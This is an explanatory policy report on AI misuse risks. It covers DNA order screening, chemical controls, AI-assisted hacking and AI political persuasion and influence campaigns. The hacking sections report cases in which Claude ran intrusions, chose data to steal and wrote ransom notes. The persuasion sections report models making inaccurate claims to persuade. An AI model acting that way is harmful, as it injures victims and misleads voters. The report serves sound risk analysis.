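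A joint threshold for chemical and biological weapons obscures how much the two risks can differ, though it is convenient because some safeguards serve both purposes. Suppose a model made a chemical attack that would kill 20 people ten times as likely, and a biological attack that would kill a million people 1% more likely. If each attack initially had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening per year, the model would add 0.18 expected deaths a year from the chemical attack and 10 from the biological one. A single combined result would not show which of these increases the developer had found. Separate results would also let outsiders check whether the chemical risk justifies refusing questions from the many students and workers who handle toxic substances legitimately.

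### How DNA suppliers check orders

Some defences apply to materials instead of AI models. The most developed is the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Scientists who need a piece of DNA often send its sequence to a company that makes it. A company that screens orders uses software to compare the sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is and whether the order makes sense for them. Staff follow up anything suspicious, and may refuse the order or report it to the authorities.

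Gene synthesis companies began screening orders before governments asked them to. In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol for screening and record-keeping, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The US government issued voluntary guidance the next year. In April 2024 it published a framework that required recipients of federal life sciences funding to use suppliers that screen orders, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A presidential order in May 2025 called for the framework to be revised or replaced, which left the future of screening uncertain, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) explains.

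The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Under the new policy, researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that approved suppliers must screen orders above a minimum length through a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

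The largest improvement is in verification. Earlier rules relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NIST will now set the standards and test suppliers and screening services by trying to get suspicious orders past them. That should reveal companies that have a written screening procedure but apply it badly.

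The policy does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. This is a serious gap, because the policy mostly binds university scientists, and an extremist or a private group is unlikely to hold a federal research grant. It can affect buyers without federal funding only if suppliers find it simpler to screen every customer than to run two systems. NTI points out that nothing requires suppliers to screen everyone, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

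Congress could close the gap. Members of both parties have sponsored bills in the House and the Senate, and NTI wants legislators to merge them into a law that covers every supplier selling in or from the United States. A law would also be harder to reverse than the new policy, which a later president could rewrite as easily as the last one was rewritten. In June 2026 a group of life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). California has additional requirements for purchases by its two state university systems, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*.

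The European Union has no common screening rule in force. In its December 2025 proposal for a Biotech Act, the European Commission complained that national screening rules were "divergent or absent", which raised costs for companies and weakened prevention. The act is mainly meant to make European biotechnology more competitive, with simpler procedures and easier access to finance (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Health ministers first debated it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*, so binding duties were still some way off.

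In October 2024 the British government published voluntary screening guidance on good practice for suppliers and buyers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares the British, European and New Zealand efforts with the American one and suggests that US rules may spread without a treaty. A foreign company that wants American customers has to meet American standards and may then find it easiest to apply them everywhere, but a company that doesn't want those customers lacks this incentive.

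### Controls on chemicals

Chemicals are harder to control than DNA. Experts can often tell what a DNA sequence is for, and comparatively few companies make DNA to order. An industrial chemical may have thousands of legitimate uses and pass through many traders before it reaches its user. Controls therefore depend more on the buyer, the quantity and the circumstances than on the product.

A precursor is a chemical that someone can turn into a more dangerous one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare industrial activity involving certain precursors, and international inspectors check the sites. This system was designed for factories and governments, so it would rarely detect a small purchase by an individual.

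The EU has a law that does apply to individuals, though it is aimed at homemade bombs. Since February 2021, members of the public have needed a licence to buy certain explosives precursors above set concentrations, and some countries grant no licences at all. Sellers must ask business customers how they intend to use the product, and sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The law covers poisons only where the same substances are also useful for making bombs, but bombings are far more common than chemical attacks. It also shows that controls can reach ordinary shops and websites, although they then depend on a very large number of sales staff to notice suspicious purchases.

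In the United States, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required about 3,200 high-risk sites to protect dangerous chemicals against theft and sabotage. Federal inspectors checked the sites' security plans, and the government screened people with access to sensitive areas against its terrorist watchlist. Congress let the programme expire on 28 July 2023. After that, the agency that ran it could offer only voluntary advice, and two years later Congress had still not renewed the programme.

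The lapse is a problem for the argument that governments should protect materials rather than restrict models. Taking dangerous chemicals from a storage site is a more direct route to a weapon than having a chatbot explain chemistry, and that route is less protected now that the government no longer inspects these sites. Some companies will have kept their guards and fences, out of prudence or because their insurers insist, but without inspections the government has less information about which ones have.

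### Controls that do not depend on the model

Advocates of resilience favour material controls because a supplier who checks an order doesn't need to know whether the buyer used a hosted chatbot, a downloaded model or a textbook. Such controls therefore also reduce the danger from attackers who don't use AI. Suppose the yearly chance of a successful attack was 1% without AI and 1.5% with it. A model restriction that stopped 30% of the additional attacks would lower the total by 0.15 percentage points. A control on materials that stopped 30% of all attacks would lower it by 0.45 points, and one that stopped only 10% would still match the model restriction. These numbers are invented, but material controls have this advantage whenever most of the risk would exist without AI.

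Uneven coverage weakens this argument. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would still succeed 28% of the time. A buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen would succeed much more often. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies and public disclosures to leave malicious buyers unsure where an order might succeed. Reporting refused orders also helps, because it gives the authorities a lead on a buyer who then tries elsewhere.

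Coverage is uneven partly because screening costs money. If checking an order costs a supplier $3 and its profit on that order is $10, a competitor that doesn't check can charge less and still earn more. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a universal mandate would protect responsible companies from such competition. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole market, but the argument is less persuasive for the public bodies that must enforce the rules than for companies that already screen. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University as calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, though he adds that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the funding. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also expects a heavy workload for universities'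 biosafety officers.

A laboratory that owns a benchtop DNA synthesis machine can make DNA without placing an order. The new American policy therefore requires these machines to block any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. However, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the requirement applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but doesn't oblige them to, so many unscreened machines may stay in use for years. A funded programme to replace them would probably reduce this risk faster than waiting for them to wear out.

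AI can also affect how well material controls work. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft and partner organisations reported in *Science* that they had found, and largely repaired, a weakness in the software that screens DNA orders. Screening doesn't depend on which chatbot a buyer consulted, but it does have to keep up with biological design tools. SynthID Bio, an experimental method from Google DeepMind, puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as a way to give DNA suppliers more confidence in what they ship. But this defence depends on the model, because the mark can identify only designs from tools whose developers have added it.

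Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one of many measures, and would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals for an epidemic, whether natural or deliberate. These preparations would help even if an attacker had obtained the materials from a supplier that did not screen orders. For chemical attacks, the equivalent is an emergency service that can recognise poisoning quickly and treat many patients at once. The 1995 Tokyo attack injured more than 400 people for every one it killed.

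## AI in criminal and activist hacking, and in defence against it

Hacking requires no laboratory or controlled materials, so an AI system that can operate a computer can carry out an attack, not just explain one. Most of the evidence comes from real operations rather than trials with volunteers.

Criminal hacking usually has four stages. The attacker chooses a target, gets into its computers, takes data and makes money from the attack. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock the victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. Many gangs now also threaten to publish the data they have copied, and some no longer lock files at all. Hacktivists go through the first three stages too, but usually to embarrass the victim rather than collect a ransom.

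### From advice to carrying out operations

Attackers first used chatbots much as other people do, for advice, computer code and better-written emails. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an early case of more ambitious use, in which one criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to extort at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

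Claude took part at every stage. It searched the internet for vulnerable systems, and the criminal chose victims opportunistically from the results. It helped during the break-ins, then copied personal, medical and financial records and sorted them by how they could make money. It analysed the financial records to set the ransoms, and wrote ransom notes quoting each victim's finances and warning of the regulatory trouble a leak would bring. The demands mostly ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. The criminal had supplied preferred methods, but according to Anthropic, Claude also decided how best to get into networks and which data to take.

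Three months later the company reported that a suspected state group had automated 80 to 90% of the work in an intrusion, leaving only critical decisions to people. Within a year, criminals and activists were working in much the same way.

Google's security researchers saw a similar progression. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described malicious programs that use AI to change their behaviour while running. Bengio and colleagues considered such programs experimental, and easy to disrupt because they depend on a hosted model whose provider can suspend the account. The February 2026 edition of the tracker reported that AI had made attackers more productive at scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software. By May, the group was describing "industrial-scale" use. Google also announced that it had for the first time caught an attacker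 with what it believes was an AI-developed program for exploiting a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack.

In July 2026 researchers at the security company Sysdig documented an extortion attack they named JADEPUFFER. Microsoft (2026), in a summary of its annual *Digital Defense Report*, calls it the first documented case of automated ransomware extortion. In *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, two analysts object that a person still chose the targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw the attack at every stage. The disagreement is mostly about what "automated" means. Microsoft also reports that attacks run by AI remain few, and that people still direct most complex break-ins.

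AI systems can do more hacking in tests than attackers usually get them to do. In the spring of 2026 two models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company without human help. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result is a poor guide to how the models would perform against a well-guarded company, but a better guide to how they would perform against the many organisations that don't monitor their systems closely. Microsoft estimates that open-weight models are about seven months behind closed ones at running such attacks. If that gap holds, criminals will soon be able to run a comparable model on their own machines.

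### Criminals, a hacktivist and a group of students

Anthropic gave its most detailed accounts of non-state hacking in September 2026. Several concern ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data on a large scale and threatens to leak it unless the victim pays. One group of suspected affiliates broke into a firm that supplies software to other businesses, and used that access to take data from about 200 of its clients. The group also collected login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

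In another breach of a software supplier, an attacker using Claude took data from thousands of client organisations. Other suspected affiliates stole millions of payment card records from a technology provider and got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

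The newer cases stand out because a few people did a great deal of work quickly. The number of victims does not show what AI added, because criminals have long known that one supplier can lead them to many clients. RUSI recounts that the ransomware gang Cl0p took data relating to more than a thousand victims through a single flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, before AI agents could do such work.

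In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone used stolen access to Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. Data stolen from other victims included lists of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and applications from students, some of them minors. The hacktivist also built a search tool that exposed supporters of the targeted movement by name, and figures on ransom payments would not include any of the harm from these attacks.

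A Russian-speaking criminal attacked hotel booking platforms, demanding between $1.5 million and $2.5 million after one theft, and then turned to the AI industry. The attacker found one approach that worked and repeated it with small changes against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt to do so failed.

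The group that included two Chinese undergraduates may not be a non-state actor, for the reasons given earlier. Its members set AI agents to look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, and the agents kept searching while the members were away. One line of this work produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Suspected flaws may turn out to be harmless or impossible to exploit, but the group confirmed several flaws in one major security product in its own laboratory. It also took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

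Anthropic stresses that none of these operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack. Finding new flaws is an old practice, so this holds even for the hacktivist, who used a previously undocumented flaw, and the students, who were looking for others. The company argues that AI has mainly changed the cost of attacks. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of bringing in a $60,000 ransom, so it is worth $3,000 on average. A gang that has to spend $5,000 on labour for each attempt would leave that victim alone. If agents cut the labour cost to $500, the victim becomes worth attacking.

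### What separates high-risk users

Anthropic chose the September cases because they were unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, limited to those with enough detail to analyse. It matches 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

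The score is the sum of how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential damage. Risk formulas in security often multiply their terms, so a zero in any term makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues added theirs so that a user who had built working malicious software would score high even if no victim was known. Their score therefore measures how much attention an account deserves rather than how likely an attack is to succeed.

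Most users wanted help with preparation. About two-thirds used Claude to develop malicious software, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Those 54 scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and moving between computers predicted a high score better than any other activity.

The signs that investigators traditionally rely on were only weakly related to the score. A user's technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the variety of methods used had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so each can account for only 7 or 8% of the variation. The suspected state campaign of November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 methods, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the operators connected the model to other tools, which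 let it go from one stage of an attack to the next with little supervision.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample contains only accounts that the company caught and could describe in detail, so it can't show whether the number of attackers grew. Because the score counts the model's contribution and the potential damage, work inside a live network tends to score highly almost by definition. The study is more useful for deciding which accounts a provider should investigate first than for measuring the danger to the public.

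### Has AI removed the skill gap?

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says that AI has removed state hackers' advantage in skill over lone criminals. Anthropic itself claims that sophisticated attacks no longer require skilled attackers. It observed criminals who set a general goal, left the details to the AI and often did not understand the networks they had broken into. In 2025 Anthropic had also described people with few technical skills using AI to develop ransomware, which it said would once have taken years of training.

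For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of ordinary offenders, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected almost 98,000 discussions related to AI from underground forums between November 2022 and December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. They found that beginners got little from AI coding tools, because they could already download ready-made attack programs that take little skill to use. Those who benefited were mostly people who could already program and used AI to save time on routine work. Many newcomers also wanted the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge, and a chatbot was a poor substitute for that company.

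The study's title refers to two possible futures. In the first, one person runs a whole criminal business with AI agents. In the second, AI coding tools bring in more beginners and let criminals work with smaller staffs, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same. Hughes and colleagues found signs of both, in less dramatic forms. Criminals had mainly adopted AI where they already relied on automation, such as in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams.

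Hughes and colleagues later extended their study to forum discussions up to July 2026. From January, the use of Claude for coding spread quickly on the forums, as it did in legitimate companies. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results, and many people who finished an AI-assisted project failed to make money from it. Forum members discussed using agents mostly for dull administrative work. They also found safeguards harder to get round than before, which suggests that even imperfect safeguards hinder criminals.

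Forum posts are a poor source on professional gangs, which have good reasons to keep their methods private. A lone hacktivist with stolen access to AI might never post. But if AI had turned large numbers of beginners into capable hackers, they would probably have boasted about it on the forums, where members respect technical skill.

There is better evidence that AI replaces labour in hacking than that it replaces skill. The ShinyHunters affiliates came from an established criminal scene, and the Chinese undergraduates were studying computing. AI let them do the work of a larger team, but nobody knows how well a complete beginner would have done with the same tools. Bengio and colleagues thought some attackers would probably not have launched their attacks without AI, but found it unclear whether AI had enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' level of skill. Cases since then make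 it more likely that it has, but don't settle the question. It is too strong to say that AI has removed the skill gap, at least for people who don't know what to ask an agent to do.

### Has total damage risen?

Two widely reported figures don't show how many ransomware attacks would have happened without AI. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) reports what victims believe, and victims rarely know which tools an attacker used. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* gives a higher figure, but a link to AI could mean anything from a tidied-up email to an agent that ran the whole attack.

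Total ransom payments have not risen much, if at all. According to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis counted $820 million in payments in 2025, down 8% from $892 million in 2024. Its first estimate for 2024 was only $813 million, because it continues to find payments after the year ends. If the 2025 figure grows by the same proportion, it will reach about $900 million, slightly above 2024. The median payment, however, rose by 368% to nearly $60,000, while a smaller share of victims paid.

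If all 17 victims of the August 2025 criminal had each paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, or about 1% of the year's payments. An operation that is remarkable for one person can therefore be too small to show up in a global total.

The growth in known victims is clearer. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 6,256 ransomware victims in the first half of 2026, up 45% on a year earlier. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counts 2,122 in the first quarter, more than double the 977 of early 2024 but 12% below the record set in the previous quarter. Both companies sell security services and rely on websites where gangs name their victims. Gangs can leave out victims who pay quickly and exaggerate in other cases. The two counts are also hard to reconcile, because the number of victims would have had to almost double between the first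 and second quarters for them to agree.

Ransoms are only a small part of the damage. The Record reports that the ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the ransoms that Chainalysis counted for all of 2025. A single attack of this size can change a year's total damage by more than any plausible change in ransoms. The figures here don't include the harm to people whose medical records or political opinions have become public.

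The number of ransomware attacks has therefore probably risen, but nobody has shown that total damage has, and AI's share of any increase is unknown. Bengio and colleagues explain that the cause is hard to establish because more recorded attacks could reflect AI, better detection or other changes in crime. They judged that AI had contributed to the growth in data theft in 2025, but less than other factors had. Murray and colleagues estimated that AI had raised the risk in most of their scenarios, but this was a forecast from expert opinion, so it can't establish what happened.

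RUSI's analysts doubt that AI will transform ransomware soon. They argue that criminals innovate when an old source of income runs out, not when a new technology appears. Ransomware grew in the late 2010s because gangs began to extort organisations instead of individuals, divided the work among specialists and could collect payment in cryptocurrency. Most of the technology they used was already nearly a decade old. Criminals already have more potential victims than they can handle, so finding more software flaws would not earn them much more. Even the Cl0p gang apparently struggled to manage so many victims after the MOVEit theft.

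The last point may count against their conclusion. If gangs can't keep up with the victims they have, they could profit from a tool that sorts stolen data, estimates what each victim can afford and writes the demands. Claude did this for the criminal of August 2025. People still have to negotiate and launder the money, but AI seems to help with at least part of the work that limited Cl0p. If gangs adopt it widely, each will probably have more victims, and perhaps smaller ones. The median payment rose in 2025, which doesn't suggest a shift to smaller victims, but for most of that year agents were not yet common among criminals.

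### Whether defenders gain more

In October 2026 Microsoft warned that attackers had gained the advantage over defenders by using AI for speed and scale (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*). In its full annual report, Microsoft (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that the same abilities can let defenders work continuously and at machine speed. Microsoft sells such defences, but independent results also show that AI can find flaws for defenders to fix.

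In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, teams combined AI with conventional security tools to build systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. The organisers planted flaws in real software, and one system found 77% of them without human help, along with some that had not been planted. The organisers could calculate this percentage because they knew how many flaws they had planted, whereas nobody knows how many natural flaws exist. However, planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

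Anthropic has tested its Mythos model on software in everyday use. Guru and colleagues describe the model as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic has been using a programme called Project Glasswing to study what the model can do before releasing it to the public, and Mozilla's work on Firefox shows what a defender can do with early access. A browser maker is an ideal user of such a tool because, unlike a hospital running twenty-year-old equipment, it owns the code, employs people who can judge each finding, and can send repairs to its users automatically.

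It would be better to prevent the flaws in the first place. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made components that programmers build into their own software. A proof shows that a program has a stated property, such as never crashing in a certain way, for every input the proof covers, whereas testing checks only the inputs somebody has tried. Such proofs used to take experts years, so few projects had them. A proof holds until the code changes, however good attackers' models become. But it covers only the stated property, and a program can still be unsafe in a way that nobody thought to rule out.

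Better code also does not stop the most common ways attackers get in. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had been hit by ransomware in the previous year. Malicious email and phishing accounted for half of the attacks, stolen credentials for 23%, and exploited software flaws for 18%, down from 32% a year earlier. Even if AI had repaired every software flaw, more than four-fifths of these attacks could still have happened. Sophos sells email protection and recommends spending more on it, but the figures support its point that repairing software is not enough.

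Defenders also need more reliable AI tools than attackers do. A power company needs to know that an AI security tool won't shut down something important by mistake, whereas an attacker whose agent fails on one victim can try the next. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools, which slows their adoption where reliability matters most.

### The delay between a repair and its installation

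Finding a flaw helps a defender only once the fix is running on the computers that need it. The software's maker first has to write, test and publish the fix, usually called a patch. Each organisation that uses the software then has to learn of the patch, find the affected machines, check that the patch won't break anything and choose a time when it can restart them without disrupting its work. A phone may update overnight, but a factory or hospital may wait months for a suitable moment, and a device whose maker has gone out of business may never get a patch.

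Publishing a patch also helps attackers. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the patch repaired, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Microsoft quotes its own security testers as saying that "a patch is also a disclosure". AI makes this comparison faster and more reliable, so installing patches quickly matters more than it used to.

The faster attackers can develop an attack, the more machines they will find unpatched. Suppose that defenders patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every ten days. An attacker who needs 30 days to develop an attack will find 12.5% of the machines still open, while one who needs a single day will find 93%. If defenders worked twice as fast, the one-day attacker would still find 87% open, but attackers would have less time to reach each machine because the average machine would be exposed for half as long.

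Attackers have become much faster, though most of the change came before current AI. Google's researchers measure the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw it repairs. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average as 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. The negative numbers mean that, on average, attacks began before the patch was released. Of the 70-day fall, 64 days came by 2024, when AI agents could not yet run attacks. AI may be speeding up attackers now, but other causes must explain most of the earlier change.

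Prompt patching can't prevent attacks that begin before a patch exists. According to Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), espionage groups deliberately target equipment at the edge of a network, such as routers, which usually lacks the software that detects intruders. Owners of this equipment may need other protections, such as disconnecting devices that don't have to be online and dividing the network so that one break-in doesn't expose everything.

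AI may increase the backlog of unpatched software flaws before reducing it. Microsoft expected a record 72,000 newly catalogued flaws in 2026, or almost 200 a day. It predicts that the number of known but unpatched flaws will rise sharply for several years and then fall. The later fall would be consistent with Mozilla's argument that the number of flaws is finite, although new software, much of it now written by AI, keeps adding more.

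Attackers never use most flaws, so defenders can choose which to repair first. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added just over 110 flaws to its list of those attackers are known to use. At Microsoft's predicted rate, about 42,000 new flaws would have appeared in those seven months, or roughly 380 for each one added to the list. The list covers only the attacks CISA knows about. Most entries appeared within a week of the flaw's disclosure, so an organisation that repairs the listed flaws first still has to act within days.

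Organisations that can't act that quickly, such as small companies, local governments and hospitals with old equipment and few technical staff, are the most exposed. Microsoft found that the AI-run break-ins it observed consistently began with internet-connected services whose flaws were already known. Large software makers may gain more from AI than attackers do, because they can repair a flaw once for all their users. Their smaller customers may still lose, because attackers can study a repair to find the flaw in systems that haven't installed it. Automatic updates and help with replacing old equipment would probably do more for these customers than tools that find more flaws.

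## Political persuasion and covert influence campaigns

A covert influence campaign tries to shift public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Warnings about AI and such campaigns often treat three claims as one: AI-written text can change people's minds, AI makes campaigns cheap, and the campaigns change elections or other outcomes. Each can be true without the others. A cheap campaign may have no readers, and readers whose views shift slightly may still vote the same way.

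### How far a conversation moves people

The largest experiments on AI persuasion took place in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults through a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

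A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's views by almost 12 points, while a version from the previous August shifted them by less than 9. The two were about the same size, so the difference came from how OpenAI had refined the newer one after its main training. Small groups can do some of this refining too. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model that shifted views by about 6 points and added a second model trained to recognise persuasive replies. This raised the shift to about 9 points, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o.

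In these experiments, giving the model personal information added only 0.4 points on average, although many people fear that AI will exploit such information to find each voter's weak spot. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and it found no clear benefit from interaction. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Their result carries more weight because their British sample was very large.

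Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Those told to use facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those simply told to be persuasive. But the extra claims were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by about 16 points, and by more than 26 among those who initially disagreed, but that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

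The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims, not the reason the models persuade. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. In these conversations, therefore, a propagandist would not have become more persuasive by lying, or less persuasive by being careless about the truth.

Lin and colleagues tested support for candidates rather than policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. One of the researchers told Science in Poland that the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 2.3 points out of 100, and the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9. Shifts before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points, according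 to Smithsonian Magazine. Facts mattered here too, since the effect in Canada fell by more than half when the model could not use them. Across countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

People can move several points on these scales without changing their vote. A Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14, for example, will almost certainly still vote for Trump.

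### AI against human persuaders

Persuasive AI is less alarming if good human campaigners are just as persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. AI moved political attitudes by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people and 6.9 for professional canvassers. Elite debaters, including four world champions, achieved 8.3 points on topics they had chosen and researched for about eight hours. After coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they achieved 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

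The AI won mainly because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could barely tell which partners had made things up.

AI also persuaded participants to give more money than canvassers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to AI raised the average gift by 21p and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7p. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

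Changes in attitude faded too. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of the effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained. The 2026 study followed people for five to ten months, by which time the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A two-point shift is remarkable so long after one conversation, but the lasting change was much smaller than the immediate one.

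The experiments also differ from ordinary life. Participants had agreed to take part, were paid, and gave a political argument their attention, for a median of 14 minutes in the 2026 study. No opponent answered the model. Nature Asia notes that participants in the study by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them. Someone scrolling through a feed may skip a post within a second, see a friend's rebuttal below it, or never open it because they dislike politics. The people least willing to join a study may also be the hardest to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sustain such conversations outside a paid survey.

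### What AI saves a campaign

In September 2026, Anthropic described nine real influence campaigns that provide evidence about cost. States ran some of them, and companies, political operators and an exiled opposition movement ran the others.

The most elaborate commercial case was a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, which Anthropic linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The platform's operators used Claude to build software that managed about a thousand fake accounts on X. They combined census data with millions of voter records to plan messages on race, religion and royalty for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The platform also included an invented news outlet, Malaysia Pulse, and produced dossiers of false allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. Claude refused several of the operators' requests, but they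 still built much of the system. They sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

LKM Company, the French advertising agency mentioned earlier, ran about 70 fake local news sites. Each had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles. The agency used Claude to write original stories and to rewrite real journalists' work, sometimes slanting the same report in opposite directions for different audiences. Its sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. At ten rewrites a day, one writer would need almost four working years to produce that many, not counting translation.

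One person in the Gaibandha district of Bangladesh automated much of an influence campaign. The operator used software to request invented stories from Claude in batches, then turned them into videos for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and were aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote. The operator generated at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines. Anthropic found no evidence that the party directed or paid for the work.

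These cases show that AI can replace writers, translators and programmers, but not how much money this saved, because influence was already cheap. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) notes that private sellers offer everything from fake popularity to coordinated campaigns at remarkably low prices. In Kenya, where agencies commonly pay local influencers to promote a message, one operator decided what political tweets would say, then used Claude to write them faster, in batches of 50. The operator used the same method to advertise shops.

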